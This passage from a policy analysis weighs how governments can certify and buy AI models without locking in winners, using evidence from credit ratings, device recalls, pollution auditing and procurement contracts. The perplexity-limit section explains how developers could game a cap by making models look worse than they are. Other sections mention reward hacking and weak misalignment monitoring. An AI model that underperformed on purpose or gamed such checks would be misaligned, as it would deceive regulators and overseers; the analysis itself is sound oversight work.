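The finding is a correlation, and Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that were changing in other ways. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) found no link between Fitch's market share and inflated ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. Competition has also brought stricter standards. When S&P entered the market for rating insurance companies, which A.M. Best had dominated, it demanded stronger finances for an equivalent rating, according to Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012). The stronger insurers in each of A.M. Best's categories then paid for a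 second rating to distinguish themselves.

These results are compatible because a strict rating was useful to an insurer that wanted to stand out, while a lenient one was useful to a company that only needed to clear a legal threshold. The worst failures came in mortgage securities, which Becker and Milbourn did not study. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) reported that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Congress had opened the list to more agencies that year through a formal registration process, but borrowers still chose and paid for most ratings.

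At different times, official recognition kept new rating firms out, and competition between rating firms may have weakened their judgments. A government that licenses private testers of AI models could face the same choice between keeping new testers out and risking weaker judgments, especially if developers pick and pay their own testers.

### A race for the first licence

Even an honest certifier can't stop developers from rushing if the first licence is worth much more than the second. Suppose two developers are racing, and first place is worth 100 and second place 60. Each could spend an extra month testing its model. The month would cut the risk of an accident by one percentage point, but it would also cut the developer's chance of being first by 25 points. It therefore costs the developer

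0.25 × (100 − 60) = 10.

If an accident would cost the firm 300, the month saves the firm only an expected 0.01 × 300 = 3, so the firm skips it. The same accident would cost society 3,000, so the month would save society an expected 30. Which firm comes first matters much more to the firms than to everyone else.

Both developers would be better off if both tested. The payoffs below are for one developer, assuming each starts with an even chance of winning, and they include the 3 it saves on accidents whenever it tests.

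| | Rival tests | Rival skips the month |
|---|---|---|
| This developer tests | 83 | 73 |
| This developer skips the month | 90 | 80 |

A developer gets 7 more by skipping the month of testing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip it and get 80 each, although they would have got 83 each if both had tested. A rule requiring everyone to spend the month testing would leave them both better off, provided neither had to worry about a third developer outside the rule.

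The value of second place matters as much as the value of first. If second place is worth 90, the month of testing costs the firm only 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, less than the 3 it saves, so the firm tests. In this example, it tests as long as the gap between first and second is less than 12. An agency affects that gap when it decides how long the second applicant waits and whether the first gets a period of exclusive sales. EyeArt, an AI device that detects eye disease, got clearance two years after the first such device, a long time in a market where developers replace their models within months.

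The developer's choice also depends on how accurate the test is. Suppose a developer that skipped the month of testing had a one-in-five chance of failing the official test and earning nothing. If its rival also skipped, its expected prize would be 0.8 × 80 = 64, compared with 70 if it tested and was sure to pass, so it would test even if it didn't care about accidents. The racing problem is therefore worst for dangers that the official test can't detect.

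### Recalls of certified AI devices

The best data on certified AI products come from medical devices. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 FDA-cleared devices against the agency's recall database and found that 60 of them (6.3%) had been recalled. Several had been recalled more than once, for a total of 182 recall events. Of these, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for all devices cleared through the same 510(k) procedure.

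Recalls tended to come early, even after adjusting for how long each device had been on sale. The adjustment is needed because many of the devices were new, so their recalls could only have come early. With it, makers had recalled 3.4% of devices by the end of the first year and 8.2% by the end of the fifth, so about two-fifths of the five-year total came in the first year. A better test before release might have caught faults that showed up so quickly.

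The 510(k) procedure generally doesn't require a maker to test the device prospectively on patients. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall that validated devices had (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, clearance year and medical specialty. If makers recalled 4% of validated devices, for example, they would recall about 10% of the others. Devices from companies listed on a stock exchange had 5.9 times the odds of those from private companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push listed companies to launch early, but these companies may also sell to more hospitals, giving users more chances to find a fault.

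*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, examined 903 devices authorised up to August 2024, of which makers had recalled 43. It found a similar gap in the raw figures but much weaker evidence that clinical studies explain it.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
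| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a clinical study were three times as likely to be recalled as devices with one, but devices also differ in other ways that are linked to recalls. Makers had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware and only 2.1% of software-only products. Ren and colleagues put more than 30 such factors into one statistical model and estimated the one-year recall risk for a typical radiology device that combined software with hardware. The estimates had almost entirely overlapping uncertainty ranges, at 3.7% with a clinical study (1.2% to 12.7%) and 4.9% without one (1.6% to 16.8%).

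The result for missing information was also uncertain. Devices whose public files didn't show whether a study existed had an estimated 1.39 times the risk of recall, but the range of 0.84 to 3.52 includes no effect. Ren and colleagues counted this as an association because they had set their threshold at an 80% probability that the risk was higher, a lower threshold than most medical research uses. Their method also shrinks small effects towards zero, which makes sense with 43 recalls and so many factors but could hide a real benefit. Devices that combined software and hardware had a much clearer link to recalls, at 4.45 times the risk.

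*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) reports the causes that makers gave for 162 recalls. Makers attributed 42% to software design and 8% to device design, and were still investigating 23%. Design faults are present before a device goes on sale, so clearance did not catch the problems behind at least half of the recalls, although some of these problems may only appear in a busy hospital.

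These studies don't show what certification itself did, because every device in them had passed and there were no uncertified devices for comparison. They compare makers who had more evidence with makers who had less, and a company that pays for a clinical study may be more careful in other ways. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of danger, because makers that watch their products closely will find more faults and so may issue more recalls than makers that don't. Even a perfect comparison of recalls would not show whether patients were better off with the product than without it.

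The closest thing to a test of certification is a rule change for similar products. Rogers found that serious harm fell when some older devices no longer needed clearance, probably because their makers became easier to sue.

### Doing what the certificate requires and no more

Burnat and Davidson model how a supplier could meet every formal requirement and still do too little about harm, which they call *proxy compliance*. Their supplier makes two choices. It decides how open its product is to inspection, t, and how much work it does to prevent harm, e. A buyer accepts the product only if t reaches a required minimum, and then decides how closely to monitor it, m. The chance of harm is θ − e, where θ is the risk if the supplier does nothing. The chance that harm leaves evidence a regulator can use is

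p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm)

where α and β measure how much openness and monitoring help. Openness costs money and makes penalties more likely, so the supplier chooses exactly the required minimum. It then does the following amount of work to prevent harm:

e = (λF / k) × (H + Δ)

λF is the size of the penalty, k is the cost of the work, and Δ is the pressure from independent audits. H is close to p, but slightly higher because a supplier that reduces harm also gives the buyer less reason to monitor it. Higher switching costs weaken the buyer's monitoring, so m falls, which lowers H and e.

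Burnat and Davidson work through an example in which θ is 0.6. The table gives their results and one more case, calculated from the same equations, in which the government raises the required openness from 0.2 to 0.5.

| Situation | Chance of harm |
|---|---|
| Supplier does nothing | 60% |
| High switching costs, no independent audits | 37% |
| Low switching costs, no independent audits | 27% |
| High switching costs, no independent audits, stricter requirement | 19% |
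| Low switching costs and strong independent audits | 0% |

The numbers are invented to illustrate the model, so only their order is meaningful, and even that could change with different assumptions. The model also has only one supplier, so it leaves out competitive pressure. Still, a formal requirement is useful in the model even though firms do only the minimum on what officials can see. A higher minimum forces firms to be more open, which makes harm easier to punish, so they do more to prevent it.

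Whether certified developers become safer depends on what the certificate requires. A rule that makes a developer open its model to outside testers raises t in the intended sense. A rule that asks only for more documents written by the developer may not make harm easier to detect. Burnat and Davidson make the same point about audits. An auditor who wants the client's business next year adds little to Δ, however many audits there are.

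### A limit on perplexity

OpenAI has proposed a measure that developers could use as a common limit on the capabilities of their models. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gives the correct next piece of text a probability of pᵢ each time, then

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^loss

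A model that always gives the correct answer a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and better models have lower perplexity. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. As a start, OpenAI published figures for 13 of its own models. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), the logarithm of perplexity had been falling by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since been falling by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

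Pretraining loss has advantages as an official limit. It is a single number that developers already track, and it has kept improving as models have improved at mathematics and hacking, while many other benchmarks have stopped being useful because models solve them. But it measures only *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It misses gains from *reinforcement learning*, the second stage, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss after pretraining but capability scores of 127 and 149.

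Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called loss "an excellent research tool" and published Anthropic's own figures, but objected to basing a limit on it. Loss doesn't measure reinforcement learning at all. Lorica reports that Anthropic also said developers could use the time under a limit to find better ways to train models, and would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning. This last objection is an example of Holmström and Milgrom's problem, because a cap on one kind of progress makes the other kind more attractive. Reinforcement learning also brings alignment problems of its own, since a model may learn to get the reward in ways its developer didn't intend.

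Developers could also game a perplexity limit by making their models look worse than they are, whereas they normally want their products to do well on official tests. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never uses the letter Z would give every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable.

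A developer could do the same thing less obviously. If a model gave a probability of one in a billion to one piece of text in every hundred, its loss would rise by about

0.01 × ln(1,000,000,000) ≈ 0.2.

If OpenAI's figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, this trick would hide more than a year of progress, even at the recent fast pace. An auditor who could read the training code would probably catch it. Other cases are harder to judge, because a developer may have good reasons to change its training data or how it splits text into pieces, and either change can raise perplexity. The newsletter article *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) welcomes the data but warns that such differences make it hard to compare developers at all.

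One estimate of how much a perplexity limit could achieve comes from Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. It found that open-weight models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast over time as the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the most advanced private models behaved the same way, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result carries over reliably, because developers under a limit would spend more on everything it didn't cover.

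Larsen and colleagues also worry that developers would keep discovering better pretraining methods and either save them until the limit ended or have them stolen. They still think the proposal would be worth adopting on its own if an independent body judged compliance, because it would buy some time and developers could add further limits later. That seems right for a temporary agreement among a few companies that want it to work. The case is weaker for a legal certificate, because companies that wanted to avoid the limit would have a strong reason to look for gaps in it.

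### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

An outside reviewer can look at a developer's whole argument instead of one score. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has done this twice for Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic argued in its February risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

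METR's October review, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

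A certificate that recorded only a pass or a fail would have hidden this. Anthropic would probably have passed, and a buyer could not have known that the reason for the pass could disappear with the next, more capable model. METR also saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A review based only on what the company published would therefore have been more favourable.

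By allowing outside review, Anthropic opened itself to criticism it could have avoided, and developers that don't allow such review look better by comparison. METR also needs a developer's permission to see private material, so it can't easily examine a company that prefers a friendlier reviewer. The reviews show that a critical outsider can find weak points in a safety argument, but not yet that the developer became safer as a result. Evidence of that would require a later review that found the weak points fixed.

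### Required standards that did save lives

Certification can make products safer when the test closely matches the harm it is meant to prevent. A US law of 1970 led to rules requiring medicine containers to be hard for small children to open. A package passes only if most of a panel of about 200 children, aged around four, fail to open it in five minutes on their own and another five after an adult shows them how. A maker can hardly pass this test without making a package that small children can't open.

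*The Safety Effects of Child-Resistant Packaging for Oral Prescription Drugs* (Rodgers, 1996) estimated that rules requiring this packaging cut young children's deaths from swallowing prescription medicines by up to 45%, or about 460 deaths from 1974 to 1992. Rodgers worked for the agency that enforced the rules. Deaths from poisoning were already falling, so the estimate depends on how well the statistics separated the effect of the packaging from that trend.

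Viscusi (1984) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *The Lulling Effect*. In that study, safety caps had no clear effect on aspirin poisonings, and poisonings from other painkillers rose, perhaps because parents had become less careful about where they kept medicines. Testing the caps on panels of children also didn't show that many adults found them so difficult that they left them off. The rule probably saved lives overall, but the agency took two decades to add older adults to the tests, in 1995.

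Experiments provide stronger evidence. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 high-risk workplaces that California's workplace safety agency inspected at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. It found that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The standards already applied to every workplace, so the gain came from checking whether employers met them.

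Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and could choose which auditors to pay. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* that auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers and the state regulator assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories then cut their pollution.

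Both groups of factories faced the same legal limit, so the experiment separates the effect of honest testing from the effect of the standard. The result is also the reverse of the pattern in credit ratings, because the factories could no longer choose who judged them. A second engineer can check a pollution reading by measuring again the next day. Tests of whether an AI model can break into a computer system are nearly as easy to check, because the tester can see whether the attack worked. There is not yet a comparable way to check a claim that a model would never turn against its developer, so developers would earn a certificate for that by supplying whatever evidence officials had agreed to accept.

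## How can governments choose and certify without fixing the winners?

Officials can keep a market open after their first choice if buyers can change suppliers cheaply and new developers can quickly get access to the official test. Each method adds expense, slows decisions or reduces scrutiny. Hardly any government has tried these methods on AI developers for long enough to measure the results, so much of the evidence comes from other industries.

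### Several suppliers, and orders that can move

An agency can sign contracts with several developers and make them compete for each task, as the Pentagon did with cloud computing after it cancelled JEDI. This weakens lock-in, because a rival is already under contract when the current supplier raises its price.

The Office of Personnel Management does something similar with its four AI tools: ChatGPT, Copilot, Grok and Claude. More than 70% of its staff use at least one of them. Jamison reports that Adam Starr, the office's chief information officer, wants staff to move to the best tool as the technology changes, so that "vendors can compete for our business every day".

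Repeated competition is much cheaper for AI models than for weapons. An agency can give the same 200 tasks to three models in an afternoon and compare their answers and costs. But each extra supplier needs its own security review and contract manager. An agency with several tools may also have less choice than it seems, since several models may depend on the same cloud company, as Marciniak points out. Similarly, Microsoft's Copilot relies largely on other developers' models.

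Officials can still avoid competition when they want to. Wakeman (2026) reports in *Palantir's no-bid pipeline just got bigger* that, in a $244m memo, the Pentagon skipped the usual justification for buying from one company and urged agencies to find ways to work with Palantir.

### Contracts that end and lists that reopen

Governments can use short contracts to limit how long a bad choice lasts and reopen supplier lists so that new firms don't wait too long to compete. Britain's Procurement Act 2023 provides two ways to admit new suppliers. An "open framework" must reopen to them within three years and then at least every five, while a "dynamic market" accepts any qualified supplier at any time. Three years is a long wait in AI, so the dynamic market suits it better, though officials have to keep checking applications.

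Short contracts can also help the existing supplier if nobody has prepared for them to end. Google's offer of Gemini to US agencies at 47 cents each expired on 15 November 2026. Two days later, the General Services Administration (GSA) listed an extension to the end of February, the second in three months (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). An agency that doesn't know next month's price can't plan a move to another supplier, and renewing is easiest. The agency has to start the next competition well before the old contract ends.

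### Making it possible to leave

The main US rules against lock-in are in OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, OMB, known as M-25-22. Agencies must put terms in their AI contracts that stop a change of supplier from becoming too expensive. These can include:

- handing over knowledge to the agency or the next supplier
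- data and models in a form that others can use
- rights to code and models that the supplier produces under the contract
- clear licences and prices

When an agency decides not to renew a contract, it should agree with the supplier on data formats, the date access will end, and a plan for transferring whatever the contract entitles the agency to keep.

M-25-22 covers contracts whose bidding began on or after 30 September 2025, and older contracts when an agency extends them. It has no end date and still appears to be in force. A White House list that runs to June 2026 shows no replacement, and GSA cited the memo when it announced a new OpenAI deal in September. A later OMB memo on AI contracts, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), lapses after two years unless the budget director decides otherwise.

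M-25-22's biggest gap is that it doesn't apply to national security systems, so it didn't cover the Pentagon's classified networks, which depended on Claude alone until 2026.

Nobody has published a measurement of how much these terms reduce switching costs. They probably help most with software. If an agency's software connects to the model through a standard, documented interface, its engineers can connect another model quickly, though they still have to test it. Contract terms can't make what staff have learned about one model's behavior apply to another.

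GSA has added its own contract clause, which became mandatory for new AI contracts on 19 October 2026. When the government ends a contract for cause, the clause caps what the supplier owes for shutting down its system at 25% of the order (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). If the shutdown costs $4m on a $10m order, the supplier pays at most $2.5m and the agency pays the rest. The cap makes federal work less risky for small suppliers but can leave the agency paying part of the cost of ending the contract.

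Strict terms can also reduce the number of bidders. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, welcomed many of the changes to GSA's clause but still saw parts that "could hamper technology companies from participating".

### What to do about near-free offers

Usage-based pricing has started to replace the first $1 deals. ChatGPT Enterprise cost federal agencies $191 per user per year before OpenAI offered it for $1, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. Under the new deal, which runs from October 2026 to December 2028, OpenAI waives its usual licence fee of $15 per user per month and charges half price for usage, according to its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026).

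Anthropic's new deal gives agencies 40% off usage. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) notes that agencies had come to depend on promotional prices, and cites a warning from the research firm Gartner that metered costs are hard to predict. Even GSA's own AI platform, USAi, which used to be free, now charges a platform fee plus usage, according to *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026).

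Banning bids below cost can leave the agency worse off. In the earlier two-year example, the agency paid $6m in the first year and $14m in the second, for a total of $20m. With a ban, the first year costs $10m and the second still costs $14m, so the agency pays $24m.

Agencies would do better to make suppliers commit at the start to prices for every year, and to compare the totals. That way the winner can't raise its price once the agency depends on it, and competition keeps the total near $20m. This works less well for AI than for a fixed service, because a supplier can commit to a price per token but neither side knows how many tokens the agency will use.

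M-25-22 also suggests that agencies favour suppliers that neither demand minimum spending nor offer discounts for exclusivity. The new OpenAI and Anthropic deals have no minimum, so an agency can split its work between them. A ban on free licences would help small rivals, but taxpayers would lose the savings.

### Reasons and appeals for exclusions

When a government excludes a developer, other buyers have to guess why. If the government published its reasons, they could see whether the problem is a security flaw or a dispute over contract terms. A right to reply would let the developer correct mistakes before they do much damage. Anthropic had no such chance and had to correct the mistakes in court.

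Courts are slow to review exclusions. The main rulings in that dispute came six and seven months after the exclusion. A company that loses a federal contract competition can protest to GAO, Congress's audit office, which must decide within 100 days. The contract is usually on hold during the review. Congress could set a similar deadline for reviewing exclusions and make each exclusion expire after a year unless the agency presents new evidence.

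Giving reasons can reveal intelligence sources, and pausing for review could leave a compromised product in a military system. An agency could remove the product from its own sensitive systems at once and delay any wider measure, such as an order to contractors, until after the review. Judges can read secret evidence in private and give the company a summary.

GSA, by contrast, has made suspensions more open-ended. The June draft of its clause let the government suspend a model until the supplier had dealt with the performance problems. The final version lets the government suspend a model "at any time", without specifying what would end the suspension.

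### Duties that grow with the danger

A licensing threshold based on computing power spares small firms the cost of a licence but misses small models that are dangerous. A threshold based on capability covers those models, but somebody has to test a model first to find out what it can do.

A government could combine a computing threshold with a screening test. Suppose 100 models a year pass a low threshold, and each takes a $200,000 screening test. If ten of them show dangerous capabilities and go on to a $20m review, the total cost is $220m, compared with $2bn for reviewing all 100. But any dangerous model that the screening test misses would go on sale without a full review.

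### Approvals that run out

A permanent approval lets an early product stay on sale under a lower standard than newer products have to meet. If the approval expires, its holder has to produce new evidence and meet the current standard. Under the EU's AI Act, certificates from outside assessors last at most five years for AI in regulated products and four for other high-risk uses.

Those periods are far too long for frontier models, which developers replace within months. A frontier model's approval should end when something important changes, such as its capabilities or the tools it can use. METR's October judgment that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, for example, should not cover a much more capable successor. GSA's clause is a weak version of this. It gives a supplier seven days to report a change that materially weakens a model's safeguards or performance, but it doesn't require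 the agency to approve the model again.

Expiry can also remove good products from the market if the agency can't process renewals in time. A 2017 EU law required makers of existing medical devices to get new certificates under stricter rules. The EU had too few accredited assessors, so hospitals risked losing devices they needed. In 2023 the EU moved the deadline from 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk.

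A government could let an old approval stay valid while officials consider a renewal application, but a long queue would then protect the established firms again. Renewal also adds a fixed cost, which weighs most on small firms unless the government requires less evidence when the risk is lower.

### Sharing evidence between firms and countries

Later applicants spend less if they can use what the first one learned. Since 1984, makers of generic drugs in the United States have been able to rely on the original manufacturer's trials, and generics now fill about nine in ten prescriptions there. The original maker of a new drug usually gets five years before rivals can apply, so it still has a reason to run the trials.

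US pesticide law gives a company exclusive use of its safety data for a period. After that, a later applicant can cite the data if it offers to share the cost, and arbitrators settle the amount if the companies can't agree. Under a similar rule for AI, if the first developer spent $30m working out how to test a new danger and three followers each paid an equal share, the cost to each of the four would be $7.5m.

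Letting later developers reuse the first developer's test methods would work better than letting them reuse its results. A generic drug contains the same active ingredient as the original, but two AI models can behave very differently, so each still has to be tested. Officials also have to accept new methods. Otherwise, later developers may copy the first developer's design to make approval easier, as some medical device makers do with predicates, the already cleared devices to which new ones are compared.

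Countries can also share evidence. The United States and the European Union already accept each other's inspections of drug factories, although each still decides which drugs to approve. AI regulators could likewise accept foreign test results but apply their own pass marks. A developer would then pay for one set of tests instead of one for each country. If regulators accepted one another's approvals as well, developers would apply to the most lenient country first.

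### Paying for small firms' tests

Governments can pay for tests so that the cost doesn't keep small firms away. The computing cost seems manageable. METR used about $400,000 of computing credits in 2026 to investigate how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Fifty investigations of that size would use $20m, less than 1% of what US agencies commit to AI contracts each year.

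Finding testers would be harder. A government that pays for more tests without training more testers will mostly lengthen the queue. It may also pay to test products that have no chance of passing, so a small application fee would be sensible.

### Private verifiers with public licences

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed *regulatory markets* to address governments' shortage of expertise. A government would set the safety results it wants and license private firms to regulate developers, and each developer would have to hire one. The firms would compete to find better and cheaper methods, while the government checked their results and withdrew licences from those that failed.

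Several American legislatures have taken up parts of the idea, usually calling the private firms independent verification organisations.

| Legislature | Status | What it provides for |
|---|---|---|
| California | Signed, September 2026 | Certified verifiers by January 2028, and a register of AI auditors |
| Illinois | Enacted, 2026 | Compulsory independent audits from 2028 |
| Virginia | Enacted, 2026 | A study of whether to license verifiers |
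| Minnesota | In committee, April 2026 | Licences for verifiers |
| US Congress | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Federal licences for verifiers that large frontier developers would hire |

In July the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described Illinois's audit requirement as the only one in US AI law. The start date comes from an audit firm's blog post, *AI Regulatory Compliance in 2026* (Rieben, 2026). CIO Dive reported that California's two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, had been signed. AB 1405 sets independence standards for auditors. Virginia drew back from a stronger plan, a bill introduced in the Virginia General Assembly (2026) that would have had a state agency license verifiers immediately. The Minnesota entry comes from FastDemocracy's *HF 4544* (2026). No licensed verifier is known to have judged a frontier model under any of these schemes, so there are no results to assess.

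Who pays the verifier may matter more than who licenses it. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) describes an existing conflict of interest in which cloud companies pay the outside assessors who check them for the federal government. OpenAI gave METR the computing credits for the Hugging Face inquiry, so even a critical investigator depended on the company it was investigating.

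Suppose a verifier makes a profit of $2m a year from one developer and expects to keep that client for five years. Failing the developer's model would put $10m at risk. If its licence is worth $50m, and it loses the licence whenever the government catches it passing a bad model, honesty pays when

p × $50m > $10m, or p > 20%,

where p is the chance of being caught. The government could probably reach 20% for hacking ability, because its own testers can repeat the test. It might get nowhere near 20% for the risk that a model will turn against its developer, since nobody knows how to confirm a pass.

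A state could remove verifiers' incentive to please the developers they examine by charging developers a levy, paying verifiers from it and choosing which verifier examines which developer. A similar arrangement worked with pollution auditors in Gujarat. Verifiers could still compete if the state gave more work to those whose findings held up when their tests were repeated. The state would also have to publish its licensing criteria and keep accepting new verifiers. Otherwise it could shield the first few from competition, as the US government did with credit rating agencies.

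### Secret questions

Developers find it harder to train a model for a test they can't see. M-25-22 requires agencies that evaluate an AI system independently to use data they have chosen themselves. The supplier should not have access to this data, which should be as close as possible to what the system will meet in real use. Car makers' neglect of the passenger side suggests that unannounced changes to a test can reveal a lot.

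When tests are secret, new firms can't tell what to prepare for and lose the kind of guidance that sped up approval for later device makers. An agency can publish the dangers it tests for, its method and the pass mark, and keep only the questions secret. But if the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer may be able to record the questions. To prevent this, officials would have to run the model on government systems or use each question only once, which makes testing slower and more expensive.

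### Where the aims conflict

Adding suppliers makes an agency safer from some failures and more exposed to others. Suppose each supplier has a 2% chance each year of a security breach, independent of the others. With one supplier, the agency's chance of a breach is 2%. With three suppliers that all hold its data, the chance of at least one breach is

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%.

The chance that all three suppliers suffer a breach in the same year is 0.0008%. An agency that mostly fears a leak should therefore use fewer suppliers, and an agency that mostly fears losing the service should use more. It can also divide its data so that no supplier holds everything. If all three suppliers run on the same cloud, their risks aren't independent, and the agency gets less protection than the calculation suggests.

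Easier entry can also weaken checks on the firms that enter. A testing office with 1,000 hours of expert time can spend 200 hours on each of five applicants but only 50 on each of 20. In its clause, GSA chose stricter checks over easier entry. The clause exempts fully open models, whose makers publish their code and data, from certain rules on foreign control that contractors would otherwise have to pass on, but it doesn't exempt models with only their weights published. This may be sensible for security, but small firms often build on those models.

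### Buying a model for 100,000 staff

The cost of keeping options open is easier to judge by looking at a single purchase. Suppose an agency wants a general-purpose model for 100,000 employees for five years. The prices below are assumptions, but the first is close to what federal agencies paid for ChatGPT Enterprise before the $1 deal.

- The standard price is $180 per employee per year, or $18m in total.
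- Each supplier costs the agency $2m to connect and review, and then $0.5m a year to manage.
- Changing from one supplier to another costs $18m. This includes $14m for two hours of each employee's time at $70 an hour, $2m to connect the new supplier and $2m to rebuild the agency's own software.

If the agency chooses one supplier without fixing later prices, the winner offers the first year free. It can then charge $22.5m a year for the remaining four years, which is the standard price plus the switching cost spread over those years. Fees total $90m, and running the contract adds $4.5m.

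Suppose the agency chooses three suppliers and competition for each task keeps fees at $18m a year. It again pays $90m in fees, but connecting and managing three suppliers costs $13.5m. If nothing goes wrong, the three-supplier award costs $9m more.

| Situation | One supplier | Three suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Switching costs $18m, nothing goes wrong | $94.5m | $103.5m |
| Switching costs $54m, later prices not fixed | $130.5m | $103.5m |
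| Switching costs $54m, all prices fixed at the start | $94.5m | $103.5m |
| Switching costs $18m, a supplier is excluded after two years | $117m | $108m |

In the second row, staff have built so much on one model that leaving it costs three times as much. The supplier can now charge $31.5m a year. Its free first year saved the agency only $18m, and the agency doesn't recover the rest of the overcharge because the supplier can't easily bid below zero. Without fixed prices, using three suppliers is cheaper if switching costs more than $27m, or $270 per employee.

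In the last row, the agency with one supplier spends six months without a model, about as long as the Pentagon took to move most of its classified work off Claude. If the model had been saving each employee ten minutes a week, the lost time would be worth about $27m. The agency with three suppliers only has to retrain the third of its staff who mainly used the excluded supplier's model, which costs about $5m. But the chance of losing a supplier would have to be about 50% for this protection alone to justify the extra $9m.

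Model quality could matter more than either risk. If a rival's model saved each employee two more minutes a week, the time saved would be worth almost $11m a year. The agency with three suppliers could start using the better model straight away, but the agency with one would have to pay $18m to move. It would therefore stay with the worse model unless it expected the rival's lead to last at least 20 months or so.

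The agency with three suppliers could also drop one after a serious safety failure for about $5m, which gives all three a reason to take its complaints seriously. But it could just as cheaply drop a supplier that refused to support a dangerous use.
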